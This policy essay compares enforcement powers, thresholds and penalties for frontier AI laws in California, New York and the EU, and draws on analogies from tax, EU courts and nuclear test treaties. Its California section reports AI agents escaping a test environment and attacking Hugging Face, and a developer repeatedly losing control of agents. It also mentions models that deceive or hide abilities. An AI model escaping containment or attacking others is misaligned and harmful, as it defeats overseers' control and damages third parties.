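A judge can rule only on the evidence the parties bring to court, so a regulator needs a legal right to obtain that evidence. It also needs penalties high enough that most companies comply without a lawsuit.

The powers a regulator needs depend on the type of trigger. The company's books are nearly sufficient for a revenue trigger, as are training logs and cloud invoices for a compute threshold. For a capability trigger, documents cover only the tests the developer chose to run, so a regulator that wants a new result needs access to the model.

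| Power | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand accounts and other documents | Attorney general's subpoena | Attorney general's subpoena, plus regular statements from large developers | Written request, backed by fines |
| Demand access to a model | No | No | Yes |
| Run or commission tests | No | No | Yes |
| Bring a particular model or company into scope | No | No | Yes, by designating the model |
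| Take a model off the market | Not under the Act | Not under the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. New York's regime will start on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect the statements, and the attorney general will bring cases.

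CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of these laws, reports that New York legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluations from an early version of their bill after fierce opposition. California's legislators also dropped independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the Act covers. Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced that power.

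### California's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

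In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state alleges that it refused to give details of all these incidents. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

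OpenAI disputes that account. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Whoever is right, the episode shows the limits of a subpoena. A company can provide little information in response, and the state must then ask a judge to compel a fuller answer or sue on what it already has. Missing incident records are also harder to notice than a missing ledger, because an investigator may not know how many incidents took place.

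The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not cite SB 53, but the state could still raise it indirectly because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

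The reason is the Act's definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2025 the bill also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. In August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

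General laws have no threshold, so Bonta doesn't have to prove OpenAI's revenue, its training compute or what its models can do. States without a frontier AI law can use general laws too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent the company a multistate letter about the Hugging Face attack in August. The disadvantage of general laws is that a nuisance or deception case usually follows an incident, while a trigger is supposed to impose precautions before one.

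### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the Act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

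OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

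Both sides accepted that the model had passed the cybersecurity threshold. They disagreed about whether the duty had a second condition and whether the model met it. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and used substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

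The state would have had a reasonable case on the wording. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A remark in a model's safety report is a weak substitute for an amendment. The Act excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, but it does not mention a failure to follow the framework.

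The state might also have had to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was above the Act's compute threshold. CSIS cites public estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above that level as of May 2026. A model may be missing from the list simply because outsiders lack the data. OpenAI did not dispute that the Act applied to it and said it was confident that it complied, but its lawyers could have made the state prove that the Act applied.

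The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced an SB 53 case over the model since then.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, which would be easier to prove. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for SB 53, commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

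OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control. A judge could settle most of this dispute by reading the framework and the three reports, without anyone having to test a model or define autonomy. The main legal question would be whether the framework requires OpenAI to publish the tiers or only to assign them. The state could find out whether OpenAI assigned them by asking for its internal records.

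### The EU AI Office's first four months

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, unlike California, has been able to require a developer to give it access to a model, including through the source code, and to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also describes its powers to restrict a model and fine the provider. The fines cover refusing access, giving incorrect or incomplete answers, and breaking the Act's main duties.

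The AI Office has begun by requesting information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

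On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in response to a question about OpenAI's agents that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced a recall or a fine under these powers.

Staffing will limit how often the AI Office can test models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the unit could finish at most 24 a year. CSIS counts about 18 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations as of May, and Bertuzzi expected tens more to pass it within months (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold,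 but it had not committed to raising it. A higher threshold would let the unit spend longer on each model, but the unit might miss a dangerous one that used less compute.

California starts from a weaker position because SB 53 created no evaluation unit. Bonta has been building in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The programme's staff can read a developer's test results critically, but SB 53 gives them no right to repeat the tests.

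### When companies decide whether a law covers them

An information request is useful only if the regulator knows whom to ask. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, shows what can happen when it doesn't. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates.

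The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose score is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions reached in other ways. An employer can see how much its recruiters rely on a score, but a job applicant can't.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of employers had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some probably used no such tool and others could have decided that a recruiter's involvement put their tool outside the definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is exempt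 from one that is violating the law.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that a tool scored them.

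SB 53 is less exposed to this problem because its revenue and compute thresholds are numbers, and the handful of companies near them are well known. The risk is greater with a less prominent developer that trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations and publishes nothing, because the state could not distinguish it from a developer that had stayed below the threshold. A law can remove this ambiguity by requiring every developer above a much lower level to file a signed statement of its figures, even if it believes it is exempt, so that a developer trying to hide would have to sign a false statement.

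### Numerical designations in the EU courts

The EU avoids some of this by letting the Commission decide who is covered. Companies have challenged the Commission's use of numerical thresholds under two laws older than the AI Act, and the EU's General Court has ruled on several of these challenges.

The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that control major online platforms. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it passes tests of size and user numbers. A company passes the size test if it has either yearly EU turnover of €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of €75 billion. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was below the turnover threshold but far above the one for market value. It argued that its value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms in Europe.

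The General Court ruled for the Commission in July 2024, and ByteDance appealed. The court held that ByteDance's worldwide value reflected its financial strength, and that TikTok's large and fast-growing European audience supported the designation. Because ByteDance had passed the law's thresholds, it could escape designation only with arguments that clearly called the presumption into question.

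Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed how its users were counted under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Zalando had reported about 83 million users, but it sells its own stock as well as goods from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part of the site counts as a platform under the law. Zalando estimated that this part had about 31 million users, based on the outside sellers' share of sales.

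In September 2025 the General Court again ruled for the Commission. It allowed the Commission to count all 83 million users because Zalando couldn't separate those who had seen outside sellers' listings from those who hadn't. Even a visitor who bought Zalando's own shoes may have looked at another seller's. Zalando said it would appeal. The same reasoning would help a regulator challenge an AI developer that claims to be below a compute threshold but kept no records showing how much of its computing went to training.

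Meta and TikTok won their cases a week later. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms pay a yearly supervision fee that depends partly on their number of users. TikTok complained that the Commission had relied on flawed outside estimates of its user numbers. Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing however many users they had, because the law caps each fee at a share of net income.

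The General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions themselves, but the judges held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The judges left the fees temporarily in place so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

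This ruling matters for the AI Act because the Commission's detailed instructions for counting training compute are in guidelines, which are not binding but are easier to issue than the delegated act it can use to change the 10²⁵ threshold. Suppose a developer's training run comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations without synthetic data and 1.1 × 10²⁵ with it. If the Commission relied on a counting rule found only in its guidelines, the developer could cite the Meta and TikTok cases in its defence. This defence might fail, since the AI Act is a different law and its preamble mentions synthetic data. The Commission could avoid the dispute by putting the counting method in a delegated act.

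All of these cases depended on money or user numbers. They offer some reassurance about compute thresholds, but much less about designations based on what a model can do, where a court would have no user count or market value to start from.

### What Loper Bright means for an American agency

American agencies face a different obstacle when they define a technical term. For forty years, under a rule called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

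*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court upheld the department's definition because it found the law ambiguous and the definition reasonable. Today a court would choose between the two definitions itself, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

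The same could happen to a capability trigger. Suppose Congress regulates models that give "expert-level help" with biological weapons and tells an agency to write testing standards, but does not tell it to define the phrase. The agency decides that a model qualifies if novices using it complete at least half as many laboratory tasks as trained biologists. A developer whose model passes that threshold could argue in court that "expert-level" means matching the biologists. The agency would then have to convince the judge that its reading was the best one, whereas before 2024 it had only to show that the reading was reasonable.

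Updating a threshold is slow and can weaken the agency's position in court. Courts find an interpretation more persuasive when the agency has held it consistently, but an agency that regulates AI may need to change its definition every year. Public consultation on a new rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of an important one typically adds several months. At its current pace, METR's time horizon would double five times during an 18-month revision, so the best models would handle tasks 32 times as long when the new rule took effect.

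Congress can prevent most of the legal trouble by expressly authorising the agency to define the term and revise the definition. An agency authorised to update a compute threshold might not be allowed to replace compute with a better measure. American export controls on supercomputers failed in this way. Officials repeatedly raised the processing-speed threshold, but the measure of speed itself eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective for several years. A very broad grant of power is also risky, because the Supreme Court has become more suspicious of agencies that claim authority over major questions without clear permission from Congress.

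*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact. Once a valid rule defines expert-level help as a score of 50% on a named test, whether a model scored 56% is a question of fact. An agency is therefore safer in court if it has express authority to define the capability in measurable terms and does so before applying the definition to anyone. Anthropic's draft bill would remove that advantage in cases about blocking a model, because the judge would decide every question without deference.

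The ruling does not bind state courts interpreting state laws. It also has little bearing on SB 53, because California's legislature kept for itself the power to change the Act's definitions.

### What a violation costs

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of complying with the penalty it expects for not complying:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

"Detection" here has to include the regulator proving its case. Suppose the chance is 10% and the developer has yearly revenue of $500 million, SB 53's threshold. At the maximum fine for one violation, the expected penalties are:

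- SB 53: 10% × $1 million = $100,000
- EU, by percentage: 10% × 3% × $500 million = $1.5 million
- EU, by fixed amount: 10% × €15 million = €1.5 million, or about $1.7 million at $1.15 to the euro

The EU applies whichever maximum is higher, so the expected penalty is $1.7 million, about 17 times California's. The gap widens as the developer grows, because California's maximum stays the same.

| Yearly revenue | Expected penalty, SB 53 | Expected penalty, EU |
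|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100,000 | $1.7 million |
| $4.585 billion (Anthropic, 2025) | $100,000 | $13.8 million |
| $13.07 billion (OpenAI, 2025) | $100,000 | $39.2 million |

Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside evaluation that costs $1 million. Under SB 53, the developer would save money by skipping the evaluation unless it were certain to be caught. With the $10 million maximum fine that California's legislators abandoned, it would break even at a 10% chance of being caught. With the EU's fine, it would break even at about 6%.

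Neither law would deter a developer with $500 million in revenue from evading a duty that costs $50 million, because the maximum fine for one violation is less than that cost, even if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is 10%, the EU's maximum fine would be large enough to deter only companies with revenue of at least about $16.7 billion.

A percentage fine also brings back the problem of whose revenue counts. The AI Act refers to the provider's worldwide turnover and does not expressly mention its corporate group, so a laboratory with a rich parent could argue that the parent's sales are irrelevant. The Commission would probably answer that the EU's highest court has counted the whole group's turnover when calculating the maximum fine under data protection law.

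The number of violations can matter as much as the maximum penalty for each. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. If OpenAI broke the law by leaving out its risk tiers, a judge might find one violation for each of the three models, for a maximum of $3 million, or one for each of the four categories in each report, for a maximum of $12 million. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court that counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a violation could impose $25 million. A federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A violation lasting 60 days could then cost $15 million, roughly the EU's minimum cap.

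The chance of detection also varies with the duty. Anyone can see that a developer has not published a required report, so detection is close to certain and the expected penalty under SB 53 is closer to $1 million. Few people outside the company would know that it had tested a model carelessly. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general. This probably takes fewer resources than any other way to raise the chance of detection. But the legislature removed the same protection for contractors, and New York removed all whistleblower protections from its law.

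A developer can lose more from an order restricting its models than from a fine. A company that earned $100 million of its $500 million annual revenue in the EU would lose $25 million in sales, more than the maximum fine, if the Commission withdrew its only model for three months. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the testing practices that the state considers dangerous. For a company the size of OpenAI, an order that delayed its next model could cost far more than any penalty under SB 53.

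## What treaty partners can verify

California can subpoena OpenAI, and the European Commission can demand access to its models. A government that suspects a company in another country needs that country's help to do either. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its authority, and it cannot force the loser to comply. Outside the court, a state that thinks its partner has broken a treaty can protest, retaliate or withdraw.

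Evidence is also harder to get because nobody can order a foreign government to reveal which models its military is training. That government may not want to investigate its own companies, since they pay taxes and may supply its armed forces.

### Greece and the EU's deficit limit

EU rules require member states to keep their yearly budget deficits within 3% of GDP. A country above the limit can face deadlines for cutting its deficit and, if it uses the euro, fines. Each government reports its own figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

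Greece's figures changed repeatedly after a new government took office in October 2009:

| Published | Deficit for 2008 | Deficit for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 5.0% of GDP | 3.7% (forecast) |
| 21 October 2009 | 7.7% | 12.5% (forecast) |
| April 2010 | | 13.6% |
| November 2010 | | 15.4% |

The 2009 releases are in the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), and the later figures come from ForexLive (2010) and investingLive. In April 2010 Eurostat, which checks these statistics, warned that the 2009 figure might change by another 0.3 to 0.5 points, but it rose by 1.8.

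Not all of this was misreporting. The financial crisis and election-year overspending also raised the 2009 deficit, and Eurostat doesn't check forecasts. The revision for 2008 is better evidence of bad reporting, because that year was over and Eurostat had already validated the 5.0% figure.

Since 2004, Eurostat staff had made ten visits to examine Greece's deficit figures, and the agency had formally questioned the data five times. But the European Commission found that the rules relied on governments to cooperate in good faith and made no provision for deliberate misreporting. Eurostat had no audit powers and almost no way to check the records behind the figures. Greek officials sometimes passed numbers to each other by phone, and the national statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry.

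These revisions didn't change whether Greece was over the limit, since even the lowest figures were above 3%. But an earlier revision, in 2004, put the deficit for 1999 at 3.4%, which was over the limit. Greece had qualified for the euro on its original 1999 figures and had been using the currency for years by the time they were revised.

After the 2009 revisions, the Commission said it would seek audit powers for Eurostat, as EUobserver reported. EU governments agreed in July 2010 to let Eurostat inspect the accounts of public bodies when it suspects serious problems with a country's figures. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for euro countries that misreport their deficits or debts deliberately or through serious negligence. Spain was the first to pay, with a fine of €18.9 million in 2015 over health spending that the Valencia region had left out.

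The EU could fix the problem because it has its own court and inspectors, and its members want to remain in the union. Rival states negotiating over AI would start with less power to verify each other's claims than Eurostat had in 2009.

### The global minimum tax

Each country can act on its own under the global minimum tax, so the tax has less need for international inspectors, and it has none. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, coordinates the rules, known as Pillar Two. They apply to a multinational group whose consolidated revenue was at least €750 million in two or more of the previous four years, the same amount as in the country-by-country reporting rules. The group should pay an effective tax rate of at least 15% in every country where it operates.

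Suppose a group earns €200 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Before a deduction for staff and equipment, it owes a 10% top-up, or €20 million. The country where it earned the profit can collect the top-up first. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A government therefore can't shelter its companies by staying out of the agreement.

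The group reports its income and taxes for each country in a standard return. The Council of the EU notes that tax authorities need these returns to check that a group has paid the right amount. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2025) sets out how the authorities exchange them. Only 36 jurisdictions had signed the exchange agreement by 29 May 2026, according to RegFollower (2026). The revenue test is easier to check than the tax, because it uses the group's consolidated accounts, which an auditor has usually examined.

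In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from much of the system. The G7 had announced the deal in June 2025, after Congress dropped a proposed "revenge tax" (Debevoise, *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals*, 2026). For financial years starting in 2026 or later, an American group can opt out of the top-up taxes that its parent's country or third countries would collect. When the deal took effect, only the United States met the conditions for this exemption (RSM, 2026).

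The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* calls the deal "a historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty". American groups still owe U.S. minimum taxes. Vella and Jha's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* explains that they also still owe top-up taxes to countries where they earn lightly taxed profits, and Grant Thornton adds that they must keep filing the returns. All 147 members of the negotiating group accepted the package, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026), and will review it by 2029.

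Nobody doubted that Microsoft and Alphabet were above the €750 million threshold. They were exempted because their home government objected to the consequence and was powerful enough to change it. An AI treaty with a revenue trigger would face the same risk, since most of the largest developers are American. The minimum tax still requires reports and lets each country tax profits earned on its own territory. For AI, the closest equivalent is a duty that a country imposes on anyone selling models there, which doesn't depend on the developer's home government.

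### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how rivals can come to accept a technical measurement. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

*The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the Americans settled on 150 kilotons. The head of their arms control agency recommended 75, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these levels, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.

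The treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers can't predict a yield exactly. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to single "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* explains that both kinds of explosion use essentially the same technology, so without the second treaty, either side could have relabelled a weapons test as peaceful. An AI agreement that limited only military training runs would have the same loophole.

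To estimate a yield from abroad, seismologists measured the strength of the shock waves and used a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

They worked out A and B mostly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is colder and carries the waves better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The Americans had already seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

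When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. This smaller correction made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

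A few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit under the best estimate of the correction, but no more than random error would produce if every test had complied. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit.

### Random error and room to cheat

American officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty. They gave seismic estimates a "factor of two" margin, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But a state planning to cheat couldn't control the error in the reading. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of giving a reading of 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of giving one above 600.

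Combining independent measurements reduces random error. If each of n methods has a margin of K, the combined margin is

K^(1/√n)

Combining three methods, each with a margin of a factor of two, reduces the margin to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. This narrows the range for a 150-kiloton test to 100–225 kilotons. Combining methods doesn't correct for a difference in the rock, because that pushes every reading in the same direction. To correct for it, seismologists needed explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

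The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements, so the data that could have improved the measurements didn't arrive until 1988.

### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

President Reagan wanted a method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculate the yield from how quickly the shock wave crushes it. The administration put the method's margin of error at a factor of 1.3. CORRTEX requires advance notice and access to the site, so it can't detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban favoured it partly for that reason. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had placed its own seismic stations around the Soviet site, so the article takes a side. But it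 also quotes a former Pentagon official who described the same motive.

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. In Nevada, American cable measurements gave yields of 155 and 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismic readings gave 140, and the Americans said that the test had complied. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* gives a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons for the test in Kazakhstan, very close to the on-site measurements. The experiment let both sides compare measurements of the same explosions, and showed that the cable method, which the Americans preferred, could also produce a false alarm.

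The 1990 verification protocol used both seismic monitoring and on-site measurement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, seismic monitoring covered all tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December.

Better measurement was one reason, but the Cold War was also ending, and the limit mattered less because both countries had tested their larger warheads before 1976. The Soviet Union carried out its last test seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so inspectors never used the protocol on a Soviet explosion.

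Two governments could run a similar experiment for AI. Each would train a model with an agreed number of operations while the other estimated the total from power use and network traffic. They would then compare their estimates with the chips' records and agree on a correction. This would fill a gap, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published error rate for detecting training from power use. The experiment would be less useful for finding secret training, because seismic stations around the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but a training run looks from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre.

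### Why draft AI agreements limit computing power

Revenue would be a poor basis for an arms control agreement even if every government reported it honestly, because a military laboratory may have no customers. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that test scores are available only after training, when somebody could already steal the model. A rival would also need access to the model to check a score, and no government wants to give rivals that access to its best models.

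Computing power can be counted, and it depends on physical equipment that a few companies make. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and three companies supply the specialised memory. Belfield compares this with nuclear equipment, for which each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set limits on training compute: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The other four concentrate on verification and do not specify a limit.

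| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so two of these agreements would have banned it and two would have required a licence.

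### What inspectors could check today

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Most methods that work today help monitor data centres that a government has already declared. The table uses Ansari's ratings from April 2026, except for satellites.

| Method | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Available now |
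| On-site inspection | Which chips are there and whether they are running | Available now, if the host government agrees |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours each customer bought | Available now, but omit privately owned data centres |
| Chip registry and location checks | Where each chip is | Near term |
| Meters built into chips | Operations performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
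| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a declared run produced a particular model | Needs research |
| Chips that need several governments' approval to start a large run | Whether all of them agreed | Speculative |

Methods that are "available now" may still be unreliable against a government that is trying to cheat. For example, software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States have relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

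Verifying that chips are off is easier than verifying what they are doing. Inspectors can cut the power to a building and check that it stays off, but checking a permitted training run may require seeing code and data that the developer wants to keep secret. Even so, seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem for verification. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The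 10,000 figure comes from a single study and assumes that nobody is hiding the building.

A hidden data centre's size matters because it determines how long a banned training run would take. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the times are roughly:

| Hidden chips | To reach 10²⁴ operations | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
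| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A ban at 10²⁷ operations is fairly easy to verify with satellites, because breaking it within a year takes a data centre that is difficult to hide. A ban at 10²⁴ is harder to verify, because 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could break it in a month. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, but inspectors would have to find every larger cluster.

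### When better algorithms outrun the limit

The main objection to compute limits, in treaties as in domestic law, is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that amount keeps halving every nine months, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in five years. To keep covering it, the treaty would have to lower its limit a hundredfold. A hidden data centre with 10,000 chips could then exceed the limit in a month instead of eight years, and faster chips would shorten that time further.

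Developers can also stay under a limit by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by enlarging a model first trained below the limit. Splitting training between sites is becoming easier too. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Belfield accepts that the case for compute-based agreements would be much weaker if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

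This objection is convincing against a treaty with a fixed number, but less damaging to one that tracks the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres would still work at lower limits, though at greater cost, while the search for hidden chips would fail first. That favours starting early, because inspectors don't have to search for chips they have followed from the factory, and every untracked chip sold before an agreement adds to the number that somebody could hide.

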